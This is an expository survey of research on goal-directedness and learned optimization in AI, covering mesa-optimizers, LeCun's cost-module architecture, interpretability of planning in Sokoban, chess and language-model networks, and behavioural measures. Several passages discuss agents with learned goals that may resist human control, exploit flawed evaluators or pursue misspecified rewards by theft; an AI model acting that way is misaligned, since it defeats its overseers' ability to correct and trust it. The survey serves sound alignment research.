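*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* by its internal structure, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimizer was the person who designed it, because the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

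Training is an optimizer because it searches for network settings that perform well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer*. If training finds a network that also runs a search, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". They call the criterion that guides this network's search its *mesa-objective*. They compare this with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who plan for other things and sometimes decide not to have children.

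"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls TreeQN "an optimizer by design" because its designers built a tree search into the way the network calculates the value of each action. A sufficiently flexible network without that structure might learn a similar search in training, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. The two networks could choose identical actions, but TreeQN's engineers know where to find the search and the scores it uses, while the other network's engineers may not know that it searches.

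These terms do not quite classify MuZero. Its search is hard-coded, so it looks like an optimizer by design. Yet Hubinger and colleagues still speak of a mesa-optimizer when they discuss systems with a hard-coded search and a learned objective. They also describe a mesa-objective as something programmers do not specify directly, which fits MuZero's evaluator.

They suggest that hard-coding the search could make training less likely to produce another search inside the network, and could let engineers train the objective directly. One of their examples shows why training the objective directly matters. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends only on whether the lamp is on. A network whose goal is to press the button and a network whose goal is light will act identically, so training that judges only their actions can't distinguish them.

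A reward model has to predict *when* the reward arrives, so training corrects it if it predicts the reward at the moment of the press. A value function gives less protection against valuing the press itself. At one step per second and a discount factor of 0.9, the state just after the press is correctly worth about 39 percent of the lamp's first reward, before counting later ones. If somebody later disconnects the lamp, the value function may keep giving the press a high score unless it has learned that the wire matters.

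Hubinger and colleagues don't regard direct training as a complete solution, because the training data leave open how a learned objective will score situations unlike those in training. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for an agent to have a coherent objective, so even their definition can't be used to determine which systems are goal-directed.

### LeCun's proposal to fix the objective

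A designer who distrusts learned goals could write part of the evaluator by hand and prevent training from changing it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent built this way. It has a world model, a planner that LeCun calls the actor, and a cost module that measures the agent's "discomfort". The agent acts to keep this cost low.

The cost has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired, so learning cannot change it. For a robot, it might rise with excessive force, heat or a low battery, and fall when the robot encounters something new or is near people who are enjoying themselves. The *trainable critic* predicts future intrinsic costs, much as a value function predicts future rewards. In slides for a colloquium talk, LeCun (2022) adds that the critic implements subgoals. Another module, the *configurator*, sets up the other modules for the current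 task and can configure the critic for a particular subgoal.

This differs from MuZero because the planner applies the hard-wired intrinsic cost directly to the futures it simulates. Even if training distorted the critic, the intrinsic cost of a flat battery would still count against any plan whose simulated future included one. The planner would depend on the critic to estimate costs beyond the planning horizon. The intrinsic cost also gets its inputs from a trained perception module, so the meaning of those inputs could change even if the formula stayed the same.

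LeCun's paper is a sketch, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to train the critic and the configurator among the details still to settle. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes argues that the most serious gap is in the intrinsic cost, because nobody knows how to write one that would make a highly capable agent stay under human control or care about people.

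Some of the drives LeCun suggests could give an agent reasons to resist human control. An agent that avoids running out of power has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it, and a curious agent has a reason to stop people from restricting what it explores. Byrnes thinks removing these drives would not be enough, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. Treating the agent kindly would not solve the problem either, unless it already had a motive to be kind in return.

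LeCun also suggests drives such as finding people's company rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer could build these. People would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would then train a network to predict the combined rating, freeze the network, and make it part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes points out that this network might give an excellent rating to a room of people strapped to beds and drugged until they constantly thank the robot.

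The design then depends on the frozen network generalizing to scenes unlike any that people labelled, and on the critic predicting the network's ratings for plans unlike any the agent has tried. Because the planner searches for high-scoring plans, it can find ones that score highly only because the network or the critic is wrong. Byrnes imagines, for example, an agent that enjoys films of happy people and discovers that certain strange textures make a film score even higher.

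Byrnes admits he had to guess at the details, since the paper describes these drives in only a few phrases. He also thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains have some mechanism that makes most people care about others. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to his post, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address the problem.

The objection is weakest for quantities that a sensor measures, such as battery charge or the force on a joint, because a programmer can write a formula for them and other people can check it. It is strongest for anything that the agent can recognise only through a learned concept, such as joy. A commenter on Shimi's post made the related point that nobody can write a cost in terms of a world model that the agent has yet to learn. Freezing a trained network stops its preferences from changing, but training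 still produced them, so by the reset test the happiness rating is as emergent as MuZero's evaluator.

### Designed form, emergent content

In an agent like MuZero, people designed the procedure that compares futures, acts on the best and searches again, but which futures score best emerges from training. Byrnes's phrase "obviously goal-directed by design" accurately describes the procedure, provided that training has made the predictions and scores good enough to act on. The phrase does not cover the agent's goals, which Byrnes also attributes to the value function.

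*My AGI Threat Model* gives an example in which what an AI values changes while the search procedure its designers built works exactly as before. After seven years of being scrupulously helpful, the AI reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything is conscious, and no longer values human lives above the lives of ants.

Some systems fit this verdict less well. AlphaZero is given the rules of its games, so its search scores finished games by those rules and uses a learned value function for unfinished ones. A single decision can therefore combine designed and emergent content, with more of it designed near the end of a game.

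In Sommer and Schilling's planner, the form is also partly emergent. They wrote a loop that simulates a plan, scores the result and changes the plan, but a trained network determines what change to make. The network receives only the plan, its score, and how the score would respond to a small change in each action, not the current state or the target. It therefore has to learn a general way of improving plans, while the preferences stay in the evaluator. If the network were reset to its untrained state, the loop would still run but would no longer improve plans.

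An agent that starts out using search can also stop using it. In LeCun's slides, the agent first plans carefully and then uses the resulting actions to train a policy, which can later act without planning. The policy still acts toward the goal somebody designed, but it contains neither the search nor the cost function. If an engineer changed the cost function, the policy would stay the same until it was trained on new plans. MuZero's policy network learns from search in a similar way, and He and colleagues speculate that even its world model may be less useful for finding new plans than for giving the network a richer way to compute values and moves. If they are right, the built-in search explains less of a trained MuZero's behaviour than one would expect from its design.

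The verdict is hardest to defend when people set the reward by hand and the evaluator learns it accurately. Suppose a chess agent gets the same rewards as MuZero, and its evaluator learns the exact value of every position under perfect play. The designers chose winning as the goal, and the agent pursues it. Because the match is perfect, the designers did specify the agent's goal, and training only transmitted it.

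The agent would still differ from one whose goal is written in its code. If the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game, it would keep trying to give checkmate until somebody retrained it. Its designers also could not read its goal in the code, so they would have to test whether it matched the one they intended. Usually they can test only situations similar to those in training, and an evaluator can pass such tests without matching the intended goal, as the CoinRun value function could while the coin was always beside the end wall.

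Chess is a favourable case because every position follows the same rules, but a household robot will meet rooms, objects and requests that its training didn't include. How far its designers specified the goal therefore depends on how closely the evaluator's scores match the reward in the situations the robot will meet.

Even if an agent learned exactly the reward it was given, its goal could still be bad. Byrnes expects people to try careless rewards, such as a positive signal whenever their bank balance goes up. An agent that learned this reward exactly would have a goal that somebody specified, and could pursue it by theft.

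## Can a network learn to plan without being built to?

A model-free network can learn to plan, and the most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban. In the version researchers use, the player walks around a small warehouse and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A program generated 900,000 levels for training, too many for a network to rely on memorised solutions.

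*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network whose internals later researchers studied. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the standard version, three layers update this memory, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. It then outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the return. Training uses the estimate to calculate whether a move turned out better than expected, but the agent chooses its moves from the probabilities alone.

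The network was given no simulator or search procedure. It learned from rewards for getting boxes onto targets and finishing levels, with a small penalty for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 percent of the test levels. Guez and colleagues also trained networks with a built-in planning structure for comparison, and the best of these solved 84 percent. When they tested the first network on levels with seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent.

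The network also performed better when it could compute for longer before moving. Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it continued to update its memory, which raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. On the hardest levels, a larger version of the network solved 80 percent in under 48 minutes of computing. A programmed tree search guided by a small network solved 94 percent, but took 10 hours.

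Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, so they counted these results as evidence of planning. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, and ruling that out requires looking inside the network.

### Reading and changing the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the agent does. Under this definition, the agent needs some way to predict what its actions will lead to, but it doesn't need a separate world model.

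The researchers looked for plans using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. One probe used the numbers stored for a single square to predict whether a box would ever leave that square and, if so, in which direction the agent would push it. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the picture of the board, so the network had worked out much of this information itself. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

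The network built several routes at once, extending some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some levels it first formed a direct route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans. They are much weaker than the evidence for the other two requirements, because Bush and colleagues picked them out by inspection.

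To show that the plans influence behaviour, the researchers changed them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path and normally took the short one. They then altered the agent's memory to indicate that it would never step onto the short path and would step onto the long one. The agent took the long path in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer altered, compared with 28 to 34 percent after random changes of the same size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route. This worked in 56 to 81 percent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random changes.

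In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network for two billion steps and tested it on standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their box probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the network's memory so that the probe indicated a different move, the agent made that move in 49.3 percent of attempts on average. In 82.5 percent of situations, at least one of the alternative moves they tried worked.

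The average is much lower than the success rates on the specially built levels, but it still shows that the agent uses the stored plan. The probe may have captured the plan imperfectly. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually worked out a better one and followed it. The network therefore replans during play, as an agent with a built-in planner does.

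### Thinking time

Six extra thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. The network solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in those levels. Thinking longer made the network less greedy, and the routes that the probes read from its memory became longer and more accurate.

The network had also learned to gain extra time to compute by sometimes walking in a small circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to stand still for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circling disappeared. They also trained new networks that could wait in place for a smaller penalty than walking. These networks replaced many of the circles with waiting, apparently because training had favored delays whose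 benefit outweighed the penalty.

Extra computation soon stopped helping, however. The network did slightly worse with 16 extra steps than with six. The researchers also adapted it to larger boards and tested it on zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, no matter how many extra steps it was given. MuZero, which has a built-in search, by contrast kept improving at Go when its searches ran far longer than in training.

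### No sign that it compares complete plans

Taufeeque and colleagues checked whether the Sokoban network scores possible futures and compares them, as MuZero does. They found no sign that the network's memory held several complete plans at once, or a value for each plan that could be used to choose between them.

A probe reading the network's memory accounted for 97.7 to 99.7 percent of the variation in its estimate of the return, depending on the layer. But this estimate may come from the plan instead of guiding the choice of plan. Every step lowers the return, so the network could estimate it by counting the squares on its planned route. When the researchers tried to read values square by square, they saw no pattern that matched the values of different plans.

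This negative finding deserves low confidence, because the researchers checked the patterns by eye and a network could store plan values in a form that their probes missed. They thought the behaviour strongly suggested a search that improves with more computation, but that their probes provided very little evidence of one.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of the mechanism by examining the network's weights. The memory has 96 channels, each storing one number per square. They identified 59 as *path channels*, most of which stand for a direction of movement. If a "push down" channel has a high value at a square, the agent will push a box down from that square. To move a box two squares down and two to the right, the network activates "down" at the first two squares of the route and "right"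 at the next two.

Some path channels store moves for the near future and others store moves for later. This lets the network plan to push one box rightward across a square now and another box downward across the same square later.

Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. The researchers could also change the agent's next move through the box channels with a success rate of 86.3 percent, compared with 82.5 percent through the earlier probe.

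The network builds a route as follows:

1. It activates moves next to the boxes and targets that it detects in the picture.
2. Its weights extend each move to the next square. An active "down" at one square activates "down" at the square below. Other weights do the same in reverse, extending routes backwards from targets.
3. Weaker weights add turns, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.
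4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route from growing through them.
5. At a dead end, the negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few moves, which lets another route grow.
6. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The fifth step serves as backtracking. The failed part of the route fades, and the same extension process continues elsewhere. A conventional search program might instead keep a list of untried branches and return to one of them.

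One test level had two equally good routes for a box: down then right, or right then down. Both appeared in the network at first, but only one remained after a few steps. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. In another test, they made the extension weights 1.4 times stronger, and the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board despite having trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Networks from four other training runs had the same kinds of mechanism.

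### Which parts does it have?

| Part | What the network has | Does it match a built-in part? |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Weights that encode where each move leads and that obstacles block movement | Partly. It covers movement on the board, and the same weights also build the plan. |
| Planner | A process that extends routes, removes dead ends and settles conflicts | Yes, but it repairs pieces of a plan and is not known to compare complete plans. |
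| Evaluator | Activation strengths that settle conflicts between moves | Only weakly. Nobody has found a score for a whole plan that guides the choice. |

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) interpret the activation strengths as a learned value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and higher activations win out over lower ones. They conclude that the network is what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer.

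That conclusion depends on how loosely one uses "value function". The strengths don't reflect the length of a route, although the training reward penalized every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. An evaluator that scored complete routes by expected reward would have scored the shorter one higher.

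The network is clearly goal-directed within Sokoban, since it finds new routes to the targets when its first ones fail. As far as anyone has found, it has no separate score like MuZero's that guides its choices and that engineers could check for any position. Its preference for targets is part of the computation that builds the routes.

### Learned look-ahead in chess

The Sokoban network is small, with 1.29 million parameters. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found a simpler form of planning in the 109-million-parameter network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines its network with a tree search. They removed the search and studied the move the network chose after a single pass through its 15 layers.

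They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. If the network looks ahead, information about the follow-up should affect its choice of the first move.

To test this, they altered the board slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and copied the network's activity for one square from the altered board into its processing of the original. When they did this for the square where the follow-up move would land, the average effect in one middle layer was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most important other square would have lowered it only to about 37 percent. A probe could identify the follow-up move with 92 percent accuracy.

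This shows that the network uses information about a later move, but not that it compares several possible futures. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh ahead, counting both players' moves, though the probe used to detect them had low accuracy at that distance. How much the network looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

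Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the correct move and the final output did not. In almost half of them, the correct line ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was still working in these positions, but later layers favoured safer moves over sacrifices and attacks. When the researchers weakened that preference by adjusting the network's activity, the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

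Leela's network also estimates who will win. In 97.0 percent of the failed puzzles, it gave a better estimate for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. A planner that simulated both moves and compared the estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly. The tree search that supplies the network's training targets would have put almost all of its weight on the solution. A network without a built-in planner can therefore contain both a good plan and a good evaluation without either determining its action.

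Leela is also a less pure case of emergent planning than the Sokoban network, which had no search to imitate. Leela's training taught it to predict which moves a tree search built by engineers would examine most.

### Internal planning in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but a good ending often needs preparation. Someone writing a rhyming couplet may choose the last word of the second line before writing the rest of that line. Researchers have asked whether language models do something similar internally, without writing the plan down.

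Early studies tested whether probes on a model's activations could predict later text. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), one study could predict likely tokens four places ahead in GPT-2, but only from some layers. Another found that the line break between two paragraphs carries information about the next paragraph's topic. Small models showed little sign of carrying information about future tokens, and larger models appeared to carry a modest amount.

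Predicting a model's future tokens with a probe doesn't establish that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later tokens, although continuing the list requires no plan. The paper therefore counts a model as planning only if it has a representation of the later word that also causes it to write the words leading up to that word.

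Suppose a model mentions Texas and later writes "is Austin". It may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". The paper counts this as backward planning only if the representation also helps cause the model to write "is", which prepares for "Austin". It concludes that such planning emerges with scale.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can detect from information that changes the output when researchers replace it. It cites 2025 evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a planning site at the line break in a poem, where knowing how the next line will end would also help a human poet.

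These findings are evidence that a language model can prepare for a particular word or idea. They are much narrower than the Sokoban results, where researchers traced a whole route, watched it change and identified the weights that produced it. They also don't show that a language model internally generates several courses of action and scores them.

### What general competence requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

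The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the rules must not change over time. The agent receives a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. For every such goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. At δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90 percent as often as an ideal agent.

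An observer can then extract the model from the agent's choices by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 30 percent of pushes, and the observer wants to learn this rate without pushing the door. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals for 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. The agent has to show its choice with its first action. With *k* at 10, a good agent chooses "more than 10", and with *k* at 60 it chooses "at most 60". An ideal agent switches at *k* = 30, which reveals the door's rate.

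If *P* is the true probability of some result of an action, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 when *n* is 51 and 0.053 when *n* is 201. Halving the bound therefore requires goals about four times as long. The bound is less useful for rare events, because a small error can still be several times the true probability.

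Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The extracted model was still accurate on average when the agents did well on average, and it became more accurate as they learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. An agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step even if the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. This fits the earlier result that an agent with a discount factor of 0 does not need a world model.

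Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, and they conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and an observer could extract a model from it, although the table never simulates anything.

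The theorem also doesn't cover learned goals, because the observer supplies each goal and the agent is assumed to be competent at pursuing it. We can't use it to determine what an agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal, or whether training has given it preferences that compete with its instructions. The theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban network, which has only ever had one kind of goal. Its partial world model is known from its weights.

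### Long tasks without a built-in planner

Agents built on language models now carry out long software tasks in which they read files, edit code, run tests and fix what fails. Many do this without tree search or a separate value function. The model reads the instructions and a record of earlier steps, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Like replanning, this loop lets the agent adjust when an action has an unexpected result.

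Recovering from errors can matter more than planning far ahead. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance at every step of making a mistake that will ruin the task unless repaired. Without repairs, it completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. If it notices and repairs nine in ten of these mistakes, it completes the task about 90 percent of the time, even if it never looks more than one step ahead.

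Such an agent can also write its plan down, then read and revise it later. The text stores intermediate goals that the network would otherwise have to keep in its internal activity. Bush and colleagues compare how the Sokoban network revises its routes to how DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, corrects itself in its written reasoning. Neither system needed a programmer to specify when to reconsider a plan.

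An agent therefore does not need a built-in planner to keep pursuing a distant goal. But we can infer little from the length of a task about how the agent completes it. The agent could be searching internally, following a written plan, or applying familiar methods and reacting to test results. These agents also may not use a simulator well if given one. Most of the models that Qian and colleagues tested did worse when they had access to a perfect simulator.

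Having a separate evaluator makes a difference when someone wants to find or change the agent's objective. In a system that has one, engineers can lower the score of an unwanted outcome and know that the search will use the new score. In a language-model agent, they can change the instructions, but any preferences from training are spread through the same network that proposes actions, evaluates results and determines when to stop.

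## How can an observer test for goal-directedness?

A rat may press a lever to get food, or because it has pressed that lever hundreds of times before. Psychologists separate these explanations with *outcome devaluation*. They train an animal to work for an outcome, make the outcome less desirable (usually by letting the animal eat its fill), and see whether it immediately works less. If it does, its knowledge of the consequences controls the behaviour, whereas if it keeps working as before, the behaviour is a habit.

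The lever delivers no food during the test. If it did, the animal could press, taste food it no longer wanted and gradually learn to stop, which an animal acting from habit can also do. Without new rewards, the animal will press less only if it connects the lever with the food and the food with its current value.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 27 mice in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. Each mouse learned to press a lever for a chocolate or a vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, which lasted two days for one group and seven for the other, the drink became available at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. Before each test, a mouse could drink freely for 45 minutes, either its own flavour or the other one, so the researchers could distinguish losing interest in one flavour from being full. It then had ten minutes with the lever.

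The mice with two days of training pressed the lever much less after filling up on their own flavour, while those with seven days pressed about equally often on both test days. In a second test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds if the mouse left the lever alone, and every press restarted the 20-second wait. The seven-day group pressed more than the two-day group and got fewer drinks.

When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region linked to habits, mice with seven days of training responded to both changes again. Presumably the mice had known all along what pressing led to, but this knowledge had stopped controlling what they did.

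The comparison of habits to model-free learning is imperfect, though Sutton and Barto's textbook and the review *Predictive representations* (2024) both describe it. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) cites newer accounts in which habits grow stronger through repetition alone.

A planner with a learned evaluator can pass the devaluation test from one position in a corridor and fail it from another. Suppose an engineer changes the predicted reward for the right exit from 10 to 0 but doesn't retrain the value function. At cell 0, the agent still walks right, because the exit is beyond its three simulated steps and cell 3 still scores 5.31. From cell 7, it can simulate entering the exit and predicts no reward, so it never goes in. It lingers in the last few cells, which still have the highest scores in the corridor. The stored values persist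 like a habit, and the agent detects the change only when the exit is within its simulated steps, so an observer should run the test at several distances from the outcome.

### Scoring goal-directedness from behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MEG measures how much attributing a goal improves those predictions, compared with treating every action as equally likely.

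The observer first proposes a *utility function*, *U*, which gives each outcome a number. For a single decision, the goal-based prediction is

predicted probability of action *a* = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / (sum of exp(β*U*) over all actions)

Here β stands for how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At 0 it acts at random, and at very high values it always takes the best action. Among all the ways of behaving that achieve a given average utility, this formula describes the most random one, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and how well it does. With *n* available actions,

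MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/*n*)]

The average is over the actions the agent actually takes. The natural logarithm gives an answer in units called nats. For a series of decisions, the definition adds up the terms, and the predictions take later consequences into account.

Suppose an agent has four actions, one with a utility of 1 and the others with 0.

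| What the agent does | Best-fitting β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the useful action | Unlimited | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| Takes it 70% of the time and each other action 10% | ln 7 = 1.95 | 0.45 |
| Takes each action 25% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Never takes it, and takes the others equally often | Unlimited, but negative | 0.29 |

In the second row, the best prediction matches the agent's own probabilities. Its average log probability is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.1, or −0.94. Assigning equal probabilities gives ln 0.25, or −1.39, and the difference is 0.45.

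The score in the last row is positive because an agent that steadily avoids an outcome is also easy to predict from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues suggest optionally making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

MEG measures evidence for a goal rather than skill at reaching it. In a grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for two goal regions, one square long and four squares long. The score for the true reward was 37.8 with the smaller region but 18.9 with the larger one, because many more policies do well when the target is large. When they instead trained a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the scores were 34.3 and 35.4. The agent with the larger region always headed for the nearest part of it, so a narrower goal than the one it had been given explained its behaviour better.

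An observer who searches for the best-fitting goal has to limit which goals to consider. If they include goals about the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of acting that way. The observer can also miss a real goal by measuring the wrong things.

MEG cannot reliably separate means from ends either. Suppose an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent then scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. This helps an observer who can't wait a week, but it also means that the inventor in the earlier example could score as high for wanting the smaller laser as for wanting the microscope.

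Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't require a particular goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random. The other picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The measure is the ratio

*G* = (probability of getting this policy from a random reward) / (probability of getting it at random)

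An observer can train a classifier to guess which of two methods produced a policy, using equal numbers of policies from each. If the classifier gives a policy an 80 percent chance of having come from a reward, the ratio of that chance to the alternative is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A stricter version of the test uses rewards that are zero almost everywhere, which favours policies that look far ahead.

In small random worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was. Xu and Rivera also trained a classifier on the internal activity of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B, after further training that scored either every token or just one token per answer. The classifier could still tell the two kinds of training apart when the models had trained on a different set of maths problems. This is only weak evidence about goals, since scoring fewer tokens doesn't necessarily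 make a model more goal-directed.

Both definitions depend only on what the agent does, so each gives the same score to agents that behave identically. For example, the tic-tac-toe program that searches through the game scores the same as the one that looks up its moves in a table, and an observer has to change the game to tell them apart. Neither score can show whether an agent plans, or whether its goal came from a designer or from training.

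### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at blocking water, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would not change shape for a wider pipe.

The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. If it heads left, its chance is 30 percent.

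If the ice becomes so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, heading left gives it a 70 percent chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the ice should then head left, while a mouse that simply likes going right will still head right.

A further intervention distinguishes means from ends. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such comparisons into a procedure that identifies which variables in a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. They prove that the procedure gives the right answer if, among other things, the agents always respond optimally and the experimenters can intervene on every variable.

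Whether a system passes the test depends on where the observer draws its boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent by this test, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues similarly hold that a frozen policy usually fails the test, while the training process that produced it passes.

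A planner with a frozen evaluator falls between these cases. The corridor agent could find a short way around the wall without retraining, but if the detour was longer than its planning horizon, it could get stuck, much like the thermostat.

MacDermott and colleagues criticise the earlier procedure in *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott also co-wrote, because it gives only a yes or no and requires the observer to label some variables as the rules of the environment. Two descriptions of the same mouse can give different answers, depending on the labels. MEG avoids both problems, but it scores only the behaviour in situations the agent has met. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG after interventions might combine the advantages of both methods, but leave that to future work.

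### Combining behaviour with probes

An agent can fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing that goal, or because it has misjudged where things are. An observer often can't tell which from behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) therefore examines both the actions and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI.

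The model received a whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. The researchers made ten mazes for each combination of five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six densities of walls. The model made ten attempts at each maze, or 3,000 in all. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent in the smallest mazes to 78.7 percent in the largest, and from 100 percent without walls to 66.6 percent in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to superficial features of the layout.

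Another test added a key and a locked door that blocked the route, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key 17 percent of the time, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, earlier training gave it a mild preference that competed with its instructions, somewhat like that of the agent that hoarded keys instead of opening chests.

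The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity just before it began to reason. One probe, a small neural network, identified about 70 percent of squares correctly, though it located the model and the goal only approximately. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed maze. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 percent were right in the reconstructed one.

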